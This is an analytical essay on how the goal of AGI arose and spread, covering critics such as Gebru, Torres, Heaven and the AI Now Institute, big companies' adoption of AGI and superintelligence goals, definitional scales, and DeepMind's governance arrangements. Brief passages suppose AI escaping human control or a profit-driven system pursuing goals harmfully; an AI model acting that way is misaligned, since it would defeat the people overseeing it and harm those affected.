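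*Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres, argues that the promise to liberate all of humanity does not include Black and marginalised people. If so, that would be a serious fault in AI safety research today. Origins in a 1996 mailing list can be a good reason to look for such a bias, but the evidence for it has to come from what researchers now study and whom they ignore.

The goal is also older than most of the movements. In a 1951 radio broadcast, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". McCarthy and his colleagues proposed their research on artificial intelligence in 1955. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, complained to Religion News Service that the thesis "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". Torres defended the thesis's angry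 tone but did not answer the point about history. Gebru partly answers it by saying that other writers have found eugenic ideas in AI research as far back as McCarthy. Even if they are right, the ambition to build a general machine began without the Extropians or the rationalists.

Belonging to a network does not show a person's motives either. Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit because he needed an investor, and Mallaby says Hassabis was never part of that crowd. Thiel was part of it, but he was mainly afraid of economic stagnation. Lists of donations can mislead too. Globaia's list includes the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, most of which never reached its non-profit. It also includes a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, although the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

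The people in the bundle disagree about whether to build AGI. Yudkowsky wants to stop it, while the "effective accelerationists", a movement that became prominent in 2023, want companies to build it as fast as possible without regulation. Torres thinks both sides want to colonise space and disagree only about timing.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan grants part of this. Brennan compares the two camps to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Both camps assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also thinks the main disagreement is about facts, because whether someone worries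 more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might kill everyone within thirty years.

Brennan is right about this, and it limits what the thesis can explain. Shared assumptions help to explain why a few people took AGI seriously when most researchers laughed at it, but they cannot explain why some of those people started companies and others called for a ban. Torres nevertheless writes in *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry, that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". Altman holds some of these beliefs, and has written that humans will be the first species to design their own descendants. But in the emails that led to OpenAI, he and Musk wrote mostly about Google, recruitment and control.

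### Heaven's comparison with conspiracy theories

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) focuses more on how people believe in AGI than on where they got the idea. He argues that AGI resembles a conspiracy theory because the idea is flexible enough to survive failed predictions, depends on a truth that only insiders can see, and promises salvation. He adds that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy theory and that he does not mean to dismiss the field's "often jaw-dropping results".

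His main example of flexibility is GPT-5, the language model OpenAI released in summer 2025. Many enthusiasts found it disappointing, but they predicted a later date for AGI instead of questioning whether such models could lead to it. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking at McMaster University in Canada, told MIT Technology Review about an Arizona group called People Unlimited, whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two of the founders, the others concluded that the dead must have done something wrong. Cohen sees similar "magical thinking" about AGI.

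Heaven's example of the hidden truth is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page manifesto by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Heaven reads it as dividing people into those who see what is coming and those who do not. The promises of salvation include Hassabis's talk of colonising the galaxy and Altman's of abundance so great that people will want more children. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told Heaven that AGI becomes a kind of god that can relieve earthly suffering.

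When Heaven suggested to David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, that AGI was an article of faith, Krueger called this "completely backwards". He thinks the people relying on faith are those who are sure that AGI will not happen, since there is no obvious reason why it should not. Krueger expects AGI in perhaps five years, but he is not selling it, since he wants everyone to stop building it.

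The comparison fits some believers much better than others. A death proves that the person was not immortal, but a disappointing product is only weak evidence that nobody can build AGI, so it can be reasonable to respond by moving the predicted date. The comparison fits best when believers cannot say what would prove them wrong, as with people who always expect AGI in a year or two and never explain why it is still a year or two away. It fits Shane Legg less well, because his 2009 forecast will look badly wrong if AGI has not arrived by 2036.

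### The argument to end all arguments

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will eventually solve climate change and cure cancer, nearly any expense or harm involved in building it looks small. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate, saying that people are not organised to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. The institute writes that promoters of AGI only have to assert that it will solve a problem, whereas earlier promoters of technical solutions had to explain how theirs would work.

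Altman used similar reasoning to promote a deal worth up to $100 billion between OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to MIT Technology Review, he said on television that without so many data centres, people would have to choose between a cure for cancer and free education.

The institute thinks the idea of AGI has a similar effect on regulation. The belief that somebody is bound to build it soon gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI systems that already affect people, or to help their own companies win. The institute also thinks workers lose influence, because AI engineers are treated as the experts on hospitals and schools, and nurses and parents have to fight for a say.

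*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) looks at how company essays make AGI seem inevitable. In a 2024 essay, Altman describes people learning to "melt sand", turn it into computer chips and end up with artificial intelligence. He leaves out the companies and investors who made choices along the way, so AI seems like the natural result. This is a perceptive reading of Altman's writing, but it doesn't show that his essay persuaded any officials.

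Governments have spent heavily on such promises before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration put about $1 billion into the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance AI generally. Its supporters promised new military abilities and warned that Japan would otherwise get ahead. The programme failed to achieve its goals, which shows that officials can pay for general AI without getting it, although they had far less evidence to go on than officials do now.

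The idea of AGI has not ended every argument about regulation, however. Fear of AGI also led to the calls for a pause in 2023 and for a slower pace in 2026. The institute replies that warnings about extinction make AI look more powerful than it is and reduce the debate to whether companies should go faster or slower. That seems partly right, since a rule about training the next model would do little to help a nurse who objects to a hospital's software. But such a rule can still be useful, and the people who fear extinction are not wrong merely because their warnings impress investors.

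### Becker's and Hao's books

Two books published in 2025 extend these arguments. In *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker examines the future that AGI is supposed to bring. According to Lawfare, he takes Yudkowsky, Vinge and Kurzweil seriously but argues that they are terribly wrong. They imagined AI turning stars and galaxies into resources for people or for itself, and Becker replies that people have to acknowledge physical limits. This is a good objection to the idea of immortal life in space with unlimited energy, but it has less force against AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, because a machine could do most paid work without anyone leaving Earth.

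Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI since its early years, compares AI companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI*. She describes companies taking writers' and artists' work to train their models, employing low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya, and justifying both as a benefit to humanity. She accepts that they do not use the open violence of the old empires. A company could treat people this way while selling any product, so her reporting is evidence about the companies' behavior but not about whether AGI is possible.

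Hao also describes how the goal of AGI could help a company. She thinks OpenAI's mission may have begun as sincere idealism, but that a grand mission also attracts talented people, brings in money and weakens resistance to the company's plans. In her account, the mission is so vague that OpenAI's leaders can keep reinterpreting it to suit whatever they want to do next.

### How an undefined goal could pay

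On this view, AGI helps its sellers attract investors because it promises enormous value and has no agreed definition. Suppose an investor thinks AGI would be worth $100 trillion to its owner. Even a 1% chance of owning it is then worth $1 trillion on average, so a company that loses $10 billion a year can still look cheap. Without an agreed definition, nobody can easily show that the company has failed to build AGI. Its managers can describe every product as progress towards AGI and say that any disappointment has only delayed it.

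The predicted date of AGI matters for recruitment. An anonymous senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. If it were further off, the executive said, the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm that pays extremely well, and if it were any closer, there would be no point in joining. The executive may have been joking, but the remark is unusually direct testimony that some people in the industry see the forecasts as a recruiting tool.

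The history of the companies supports only part of this account. Webmind had an equally grand and vague goal, but it lost its investors when the dot-com bubble burst, so a company that promises AGI apparently needs either a boom or some results to keep its funding.

The timing is also a problem for this view. DeepMind's founders left AGI out of their motto, and OpenAI's founders left it out of their launch announcement, so as not to put off researchers. At first, then, the idea could have helped them only with a small, sympathetic audience. It became a pitch to the general public later. The AI Now Institute itself says that OpenAI first used the term as shorthand for a kind of machine, and that it became central to marketing afterwards.

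The mechanism therefore better explains how AGI companies grew than why anyone founded them. It also does not show that AGI is a myth, because people make money by selling things that work, too. A drug company profits when people believe its vaccine works, but researchers still have to test the vaccine to find out whether it does.

### What the progress of 2026 changes

In October 2025, Heaven wrote that a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything is "a dream, unmoored from reality". The AI Now Institute had cited scholars who argue that AI models cannot create anything, only reflect or remix what people have already made. It also cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Many of them may still have believed that other methods would work.

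On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. Alpöge guided the approach, but he is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) records that Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release.

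Claude could not have remixed an existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had written one. It may have combined existing techniques in a new way, but mathematicians do that too. The AI Now Institute had also complained that the industry measured progress with exams of clear, closed-ended questions, but nobody knew the answer to this problem. Unlike AlphaGo, Claude is also a general-purpose model that writes software and answers ordinary questions. After this result, it is no longer reasonable to call the goal of AGI unmoored from reality.

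That does not mean that AGI has arrived. A computer can check a proof, but most work is harder to check. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). All six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on every task.

These mixed results strengthen the complaint about vague definitions. A model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still do an analyst's job badly, so whether it counts as AGI depends heavily on whose definition a person uses. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that the definitions mostly suit the people who write them, and OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on one that depended on profit. The linguist Emily Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that even "artificial intelligence" does not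 refer to a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, a proof in number theory gives a hospital very little information about a diagnosis program sold under the same name.

Gebru and Torres's engineering objection also remains valid. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can design a complete safety test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. In 2022, Meta released a model called Galactica, whose intended uses included summarising research papers and solving mathematical problems. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got the model to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Companies can test a general model for particular dangers, but a more capable model has more possible uses, so there is more that testers could miss.

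The criticisms about power do not depend on AGI being a myth. If AGI is impossible, the companies that promise it will have gained only money and influence, but if they succeed, they could gain control over much of the world's work. The proof also has no bearing on the treatment of the Kenyan workers who, according to Globaia, earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. Krueger, who expects AGI but admits that nobody knows for sure, agrees with the critics that the industry's pursuit of it has led to the neglect of real problems such as health care.

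## How large technology companies took up the goal

Founders can aim a start-up at AGI only because they believe in it. A large company has shareholders, existing products and thousands of employees who joined to do other work, so its leaders usually need a further reason. Events just before each company took up the goal are a clue to its reason.

Buying or funding an AGI laboratory is not the same as adopting its goal. These are the first clear statements that each company was working towards AGI or superintelligence:

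| Date | Company | Who | Statement | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft | Joint press release with OpenAI | A shared "vision" for AGI | Google's progress with language models |
| Spring 2023 | DeepSeek | Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer | A new research group will study AGI | ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | Google DeepMind will help develop "general AI" | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
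| 2023 | Amazon | Andy Jassy, chief executive | A team named "AGI" will build large models | ChatGPT |
| January 2024 | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | The long-term vision is "to build general intelligence" | A year of trying to catch OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Alibaba | Eddie Wu, chief executive | AGI is the "primary objective" | DeepSeek's R1 model |
| June 2025 | Meta | Zuckerberg | Meta Superintelligence Labs | A disappointing model and an expensive hire |
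| November 2025 | Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | A superintelligence team of its own | A revised agreement with OpenAI |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, before every entry except the first.

### Google's nine-year delay

Google could have been the first large technology company to adopt the goal, since it bought DeepMind in January 2014, when Larry Page already took intelligent machines seriously. But for nine years AGI remained mainly the aim of DeepMind in London. Google's other large AI group, Google Brain, started in 2011 to explore how AI could transform the company's products, according to Google DeepMind. Google used Brain's work to rank search results and place advertisements. In 2017 Brain researchers invented the Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models.

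On 20 April 2023, Pichai merged the two groups and put Demis Hassabis in charge. Silicon Republic's *Alphabet creates new Google DeepMind unit by merging AI research teams* (2023) quotes Pichai as saying the unit would help ensure "the bold and responsible development of general AI". In a memo that Google DeepMind (2023) published that day, Hassabis recalled that in 2010 many people had thought general AI was far-fetched science fiction. He now wanted greater speed and simpler decisions. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind.

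This timing suggests that competition moved the companies more than research results did. DeepMind had already built AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Google had not reorganised itself around AGI after either. By 2023, however, the much smaller OpenAI had used the transformer, a Google invention, to build ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business.

DeepMind's results probably affected whom Pichai chose to lead the response. Google Brain had invented the Transformer, so he could reasonably have put someone from Brain in charge and kept the emphasis on products. Instead he chose Hassabis, who had wanted to build general AI for at least thirteen years. The people who worried about AGI also had some indirect influence on this choice, because Yudkowsky's introduction had helped Hassabis find the money to start DeepMind.

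### Why Microsoft invested

Microsoft heard the case for AGI twice and was not persuaded the first time. In 2017 OpenAI wanted larger discounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft turned down a deal for OpenAI's *Dota 2* project, and GeekWire reports that OpenAI instead went to Google, the company its founders had set out to counter. By January 2018 a Microsoft executive had told Sam Altman that it was hard to find anyone there to sponsor a bigger deal.

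That month Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, consulted his colleagues by email. According to TechCentral.ie's *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI’s founding* (2026), he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft. He had heard that Elon Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was close to big AGI breakthroughs. At the end of the month, Musk told OpenAI's other founders that they were on a path to certain failure. Musk may have believed both, if he thought OpenAI had the ideas but not the money. Still, Nadella was right not to rely on the rumour.

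Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) concludes that Microsoft doubted a breakthrough was near but wanted to keep OpenAI away from Amazon. Microsoft feared Amazon as a rival in cloud computing.

Scott had changed his mind about the research by June 2019. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email exchange between Nadella and Scott (2019) that became a court exhibit, he said he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed to produce impressive game-playing programs. The laboratories had since used the equipment they built for games to train language models, and Microsoft could not easily copy the results.

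Scott's main example was BERT, a Google language model with 340 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Google had described how it worked, yet Microsoft needed about six months to train its own version because its computing systems were not good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months, which gave it a year's head start on using BERT in products and building larger models. One of Microsoft's measures of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points. Scott also thought that Gmail's suggestions for finishing a sentence were becoming "scarily good" and that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

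Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief, saying it explained why he wanted the deal. Forty days later, Microsoft announced it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

Scott's email is evidence for two of the explanations, research results and fear of a rival, but his versions of both differed somewhat from the founders'. He was impressed by results in language but not by the game-playing programs that had made DeepMind famous. He feared that Google would have better search and email, whereas Musk feared that it would rule the world. The readable parts of the email do not mention AGI, but most of the email is blacked out, and Scott may have discussed AGI in those parts.

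By 2019 OpenAI also had a for-profit arm that Microsoft could invest in, which it lacked in January 2018. Comparing the two decisions is therefore not a clean test of Scott's argument, although Nadella's reply suggests that the argument mattered to him.

Microsoft (2019) said publicly that the partnership would support OpenAI's efforts to create AGI, and presented AGI as part of the companies' shared vision. In the same press release, Altman called AGI the most important technological development in human history. Nadella's statement was about keeping AI safe and making it available to everyone, and did not mention AGI.

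OpenAI (2019) set a higher standard for AGI than its Charter had a year earlier. An AGI would have to master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person, like a combination of "Curie, Turing, and Bach". OpenAI needed money for computing long before it could build such a system, so it planned to license its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

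Microsoft could accept these terms without deciding whether AGI was possible. Chris Nicholson, who ran the AI company Pathmind, told Fortune that AGI was "a kind of religious argument" in Silicon Valley and that people either believed in it or did not. Dunn and Murray (2019) noted that most computer experts thought AGI was decades away, but that the deal brought Microsoft immediate business because OpenAI would run on Azure. By May 2026, Microsoft had invested $13 billion for a stake worth $228 billion.

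### What GPT-3 and ChatGPT changed

Language models made the idea of general intelligence easier to take seriously because one trained model could do many things. DeepMind's Atari program had to learn each game separately. But a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and in doing so picks up some ability to translate, summarise, answer questions and write code, so the user can choose a task just by describing it.

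OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the BERT model that Microsoft had struggled to copy. OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the user's request, without further training. The range of tasks it could do could be taken as evidence of general intelligence, but its arithmetic gave sceptics a reason for doubt. In OpenAI's tests, it correctly answered every two-digit addition problem, about 80% of the three-digit problems and only about a quarter of the four-digit ones.

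GPT-3 also supported the idea that models would keep improving as they got larger. Researchers had found that a language model's errors fall in a regular way as developers increase its size, its training data and the computation used to train it, a pattern known as scaling laws. According to Quasim (2026), in *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*, Nadella said in October 2026 that these laws had worked much better than he would have imagined in 2018. Microsoft had turned OpenAI down that year.

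ChatGPT ran on a later model in the same family. For researchers it was a modest advance, mainly in training the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. But anyone could try it for free, and by one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users within two months.

Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba all had researchers who could understand the significance of GPT-3, but none of these companies adopted the goal for more than two years after its release. They did so after ChatGPT showed that customers wanted such a system and that a competitor could supply it. This suggests that technical results alone were not enough to persuade them. GPT-4 complicates this argument, because it was a large technical improvement and OpenAI released it in March 2023, only five weeks before Google's merger. However, Google had begun to treat ChatGPT as an emergency before GPT-4 came out.

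### The "sparks" paper

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long account of their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They wanted to know whether it could do more than repeat its training data, so they invented tasks it was unlikely to have seen. For example, they asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for scientific diagrams. The first drawing was crude but recognisable, and the drawings improved over a month as OpenAI refined the model.

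In another test, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. An earlier model's answer was to balance the eggs on the nail. GPT-4's answer was to lay the eggs on the book in three rows of three and put the laptop on top of them, which would spread the weight. GPT-4 was weaker at problems that required planning, and it made mistakes in simple arithmetic. The researchers concluded that it could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete version of AGI.

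The evidence supported the more modest conclusion that one model could do many unrelated things surprisingly well. The researchers chose the tasks, mostly judged the answers themselves, and admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version of the model. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so it stood to benefit if people believed GPT-4 was close to AGI.

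The paper improved the reputation of the term "AGI" more than it advanced the science. According to Shane Legg, most AGI researchers in 2009 avoided the term in their papers. Fourteen years later, a team at one of the world's largest companies used it in a title. Many scientists thought the claim was exaggerated, but by arguing about whether GPT-4 was a step towards AGI, they treated AGI as a respectable subject.

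### Meta, Amazon and the Chinese companies

Meta was initially less committed to AGI than Google. Hassabis concluded in 2013 that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality. According to DailyAI's *Zuckerberg says Meta is joining the race to build AGI* (2024), Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of AI until mid-2022, dismissed AGI as "technobabble".

On 18 January 2024, Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta was bringing two of its AI groups closer together to build general intelligence and, as far as possible, give it away. His reason, as quoted by VentureBeat, was that better AI assistants and tools for businesses would need advances "in every area of AI". Constellation Research's *Meta's Zuckerberg lays out AI vision with heavy dose of open source* reports him as saying that this had become clear to him "in the last year", a period that began about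 seven weeks after ChatGPT's release.

His argument makes some sense. People will ask an assistant for almost anything, so its makers need a fairly general system, though it would not have to match people at everything. But Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, saw the announcement as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI and win the competition for AI experts. In an interview that day, Zuckerberg more or less agreed about the experts, saying it was important to state the goal because many of the best researchers want to work on the most ambitious problems.

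DeepMind and OpenAI had left AGI out of their public slogans, but by 2024 Meta was using the term to attract researchers. This supports the critics' argument that AGI had become a sales pitch. But the pitch attracted researchers only because they had already changed their minds about AGI, for reasons other than Meta's marketing.

Amazon adopted the term more quietly. In 2023 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Rohit Prasad, who had led the science behind the voice assistant Alexa, in charge of a team called "AGI" that built large language models. In December 2024 the company opened an AGI laboratory in San Francisco under David Luan, a former OpenAI executive, to develop agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer. By then it had also begun to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic. At Amazon, "AGI" seems to have been mostly a department name, and there is little sign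 that it changed the department's work.

Alibaba seems to have adopted the goal in response to a Chinese competitor. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and the model's low cost and strong reasoning surprised the industry. On 20 February, Wu told analysts on an earnings call that Alibaba's "first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI", according to Fortune (2025). He also said the company would spend more on AI infrastructure in the next three years than in the previous ten.

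Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 11% that day. The company had also reported good sales, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to AGI. Alibaba (2025) counted more than 20 uses of "AI" in remarks by Wu, its chief executive, though the count was for AI in general, not AGI. The company published the count itself, so it evidently expected investors to like it.

The view that AGI is mainly a sales pitch is hardest to defend in the case of DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought thousands of AI chips before ChatGPT existed, and in interviews he explained his interest in AGI largely as curiosity. High-Flyer paid for the laboratory, so at first he did not have to persuade outside investors, and he gave the models away. An ambitious goal may still have helped him recruit, but he resembles Legg and Hassabis more than he resembles the executives who took up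 the goal after their competitors had succeeded.

Competition did not lead every company to adopt AGI as a goal. The Chinese search company Baidu rushed to release a rival to ChatGPT in March 2023, but its chief executive, Robin Li, said in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. A company could compete in language models without promising AGI, so whether it made that promise depended partly on what its leader believed or wanted investors and recruits to believe.

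### Levels of AGI

As more companies adopted the goal, it became more obvious that they defined it differently. In November 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, examined nine definitions of AGI and tried to replace them with a scale. They rejected the Turing test because it mostly measures how easily people are fooled, and they rejected definitions that require consciousness because scientists do not agree on how to detect it. Suleyman had proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Morris and colleagues objected that a system aimed only at profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

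Two Google researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, had argued that models such as GPT-4 were already AGI because they could discuss and do so many things. Morris and colleagues replied that generality was not enough, because a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong does not yet perform well. Their scale therefore measures the two separately:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
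|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
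| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system has to reach a given level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but it does not need a body. "Skilled" means that the system is compared with people who have the relevant ability, so a model's English writing is judged only against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The system qualifies by showing that it can do the work, even if no one employs it, because otherwise a law or a cautious employer could stop it from counting as AGI.

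On this scale, Morris and colleagues put Legg's usual definition of AGI at about Level 2 and OpenAI's Charter definition nearer Level 4. A machine as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks would therefore be AGI under Legg's definition but fall well short of it under OpenAI's.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) tried to make Google DeepMind's measurements more exact. They divided intelligence into ten abilities, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give an AI system and a large sample of adults the same private tasks, then work out what percentage of the people the system beat at each ability. A system could beat the median adult at nine abilities and still have a serious weakness in the tenth.

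The sample is of adults with at least a secondary education, not adults skilled in the task, so a model could beat the median at specialised work much more easily than under the 2023 scale. But the standard is also stricter, because a strong average can no longer hide a weak ability. Sixteen years after DeepMind's founding, its researchers were still working out how to tell whether they had succeeded, and Burnell and colleagues admit that good tests are missing for much of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking.

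### From AGI to superintelligence

While Google DeepMind was trying to define AGI, leaders of other companies began to move away from the term. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence. That August, soon after GPT-5's disappointing reception, he said on television that AGI was "not a super useful term" because people use it in so many ways. Dario Amodei of Anthropic already preferred "powerful AI".

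Meta made the most expensive change. After its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025, it paid about $14 billion in June for almost half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs and offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. Meta had not yet built AGI, but it had fallen behind and needed a reason for talented people to join.

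Microsoft, which had spent years funding OpenAI's attempt at AGI, followed in November. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025), Goldman and Kahn report that its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and had limited the size of the models it could train. Soon after the companies revised the agreement, Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and joined Microsoft in March 2024, announced a new superintelligence team.

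Goldman and Kahn called the fashion for superintelligence "better marketing than science", because no such system existed. Microsoft's use of the term supports their criticism. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that superintelligence would go far beyond human performance at all tasks, but that Microsoft wanted systems with limited independence that "tend towards the domain specific". His best example was a medical program that correctly diagnosed 85% of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. A system that is superhuman only at diagnosis is narrow AI by the usual definition.

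Suleyman justified the restriction by writing that nobody he had met could explain how to guarantee control over a machine that keeps getting smarter. He thought specialised systems would be easier to contain. He also rejected the idea of a race to AGI. Yet he told Goldman and Kahn that developers should go as fast as possible without causing harm, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the team as Microsoft's attempt to catch up in that race.

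Suleyman's move also shows how the goal spread between companies. By then, two of DeepMind's three founders had led AI efforts at Google and Microsoft, and Amazon's San Francisco laboratory had begun under a former OpenAI executive. The large companies were reacting to competitors, but they relied on people from the small group that had wanted AGI before it was profitable.

### How the companies describe the goal in late 2026

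Google has changed its wording least. In November 2026 Google DeepMind still said on its website that AI, "and ultimately artificial general intelligence", could drive one of the greatest transformations in history. Hassabis had used almost the same sentence in his April 2023 memo.

Microsoft still talks about superintelligence, but with reservations. Nadella said in September that any pursuit of it must "help humanity", according to *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026). Ali Farhadi, who now leads the superintelligence team, told Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5* that the team's long-term mission is self-sufficiency, meaning that Microsoft should be able to build its own leading models and adapt them to particular industries. This aim is sensible for a company that has depended on OpenAI since 2019, whether or not superintelligence is possible.

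At Meta, Wang has started to sound more like the people who warned about AGI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that he said superintelligence was coming soon and urged leaders not to hand society over to it. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without restrictions. Meta is still trying to build superintelligence.

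Alibaba and Amazon have said less about what the goal means. Alibaba's Wu told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the final aim was artificial superintelligence. Amazon has mostly shown its ambition in the names of its teams.

"Superintelligence" has become a less exact term than "AGI". In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, which he has since called "a much more accurate term". Some agencies still use "AI". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes a press briefing on 13 November, during a telecommunications failure that grounded every flight in the United States. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, replied "We call it 'SI' around here, remember" when a reporter asked whether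 AI might be involved.

Mullin may have been joking, but an official who follows the order must use the same name for an ordinary chatbot and a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything. Asked about the new name in October, Nadella said it was "as good a name as anything".

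## Whether the mission constrained the companies

A company can easily announce that it is pursuing AGI. The things the mission has stopped it from doing are better evidence of whether its founders meant what they said about benefiting humanity, especially where obeying the mission would have meant losing money or control. DeepMind's founders tried to keep AGI out of Google's sole control, and OpenAI's founders put a charity in charge of their laboratory. Both arrangements came under pressure as the research became more expensive and more valuable.

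### DeepMind's agreement with Google

When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google, Google promised to set up an ethics board. Hodson reported in 2019 that the two sides had also signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. If DeepMind built AGI, the contract would put the core technology under the control of the Ethics Board instead of Google's management. One of Hodson's sources said all three DeepMind founders sat on the board.

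As far as outsiders can tell, the agreement has never stopped Google from doing anything. It was meant to apply once AGI existed. Neither company has published the text, so it is unclear who would decide that DeepMind had built AGI or what the board could do if Google disagreed. According to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*, both companies declined to reveal who was on the board. This secrecy would make it hard for members to appeal to the public if Google ignored them, though the board could still do its job.

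DeepMind's founders had also obtained a promise from Google to limit military use of their technology. Google made a broader public pledge in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, then removed it from its AI principles in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. He may sincerely have changed his mind as the world became more dangerous, but he did not treat the earlier limit as permanent.

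### Project Mario

Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, and DeepMind's leaders used the change to ask for more independence. Mallaby describes their plan, code-named Project Mario. DeepMind would get a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Either company would have needed the votes of at least two independents to outvote the other. Under the existing arrangement, Google could overrule DeepMind on anything the review agreement did not cover.

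DeepMind's leaders also planned to raise $5 billion from other investors and leave if Google refused. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who had donated to OpenAI, committed $1 billion. The full $5 billion would have covered losses at DeepMind's 2017 rate for almost fourteen years, but its costs were rising quickly. The sum was also half of Sutskever's upper estimate for the cost of AGI hardware, so raising it might not have been enough.

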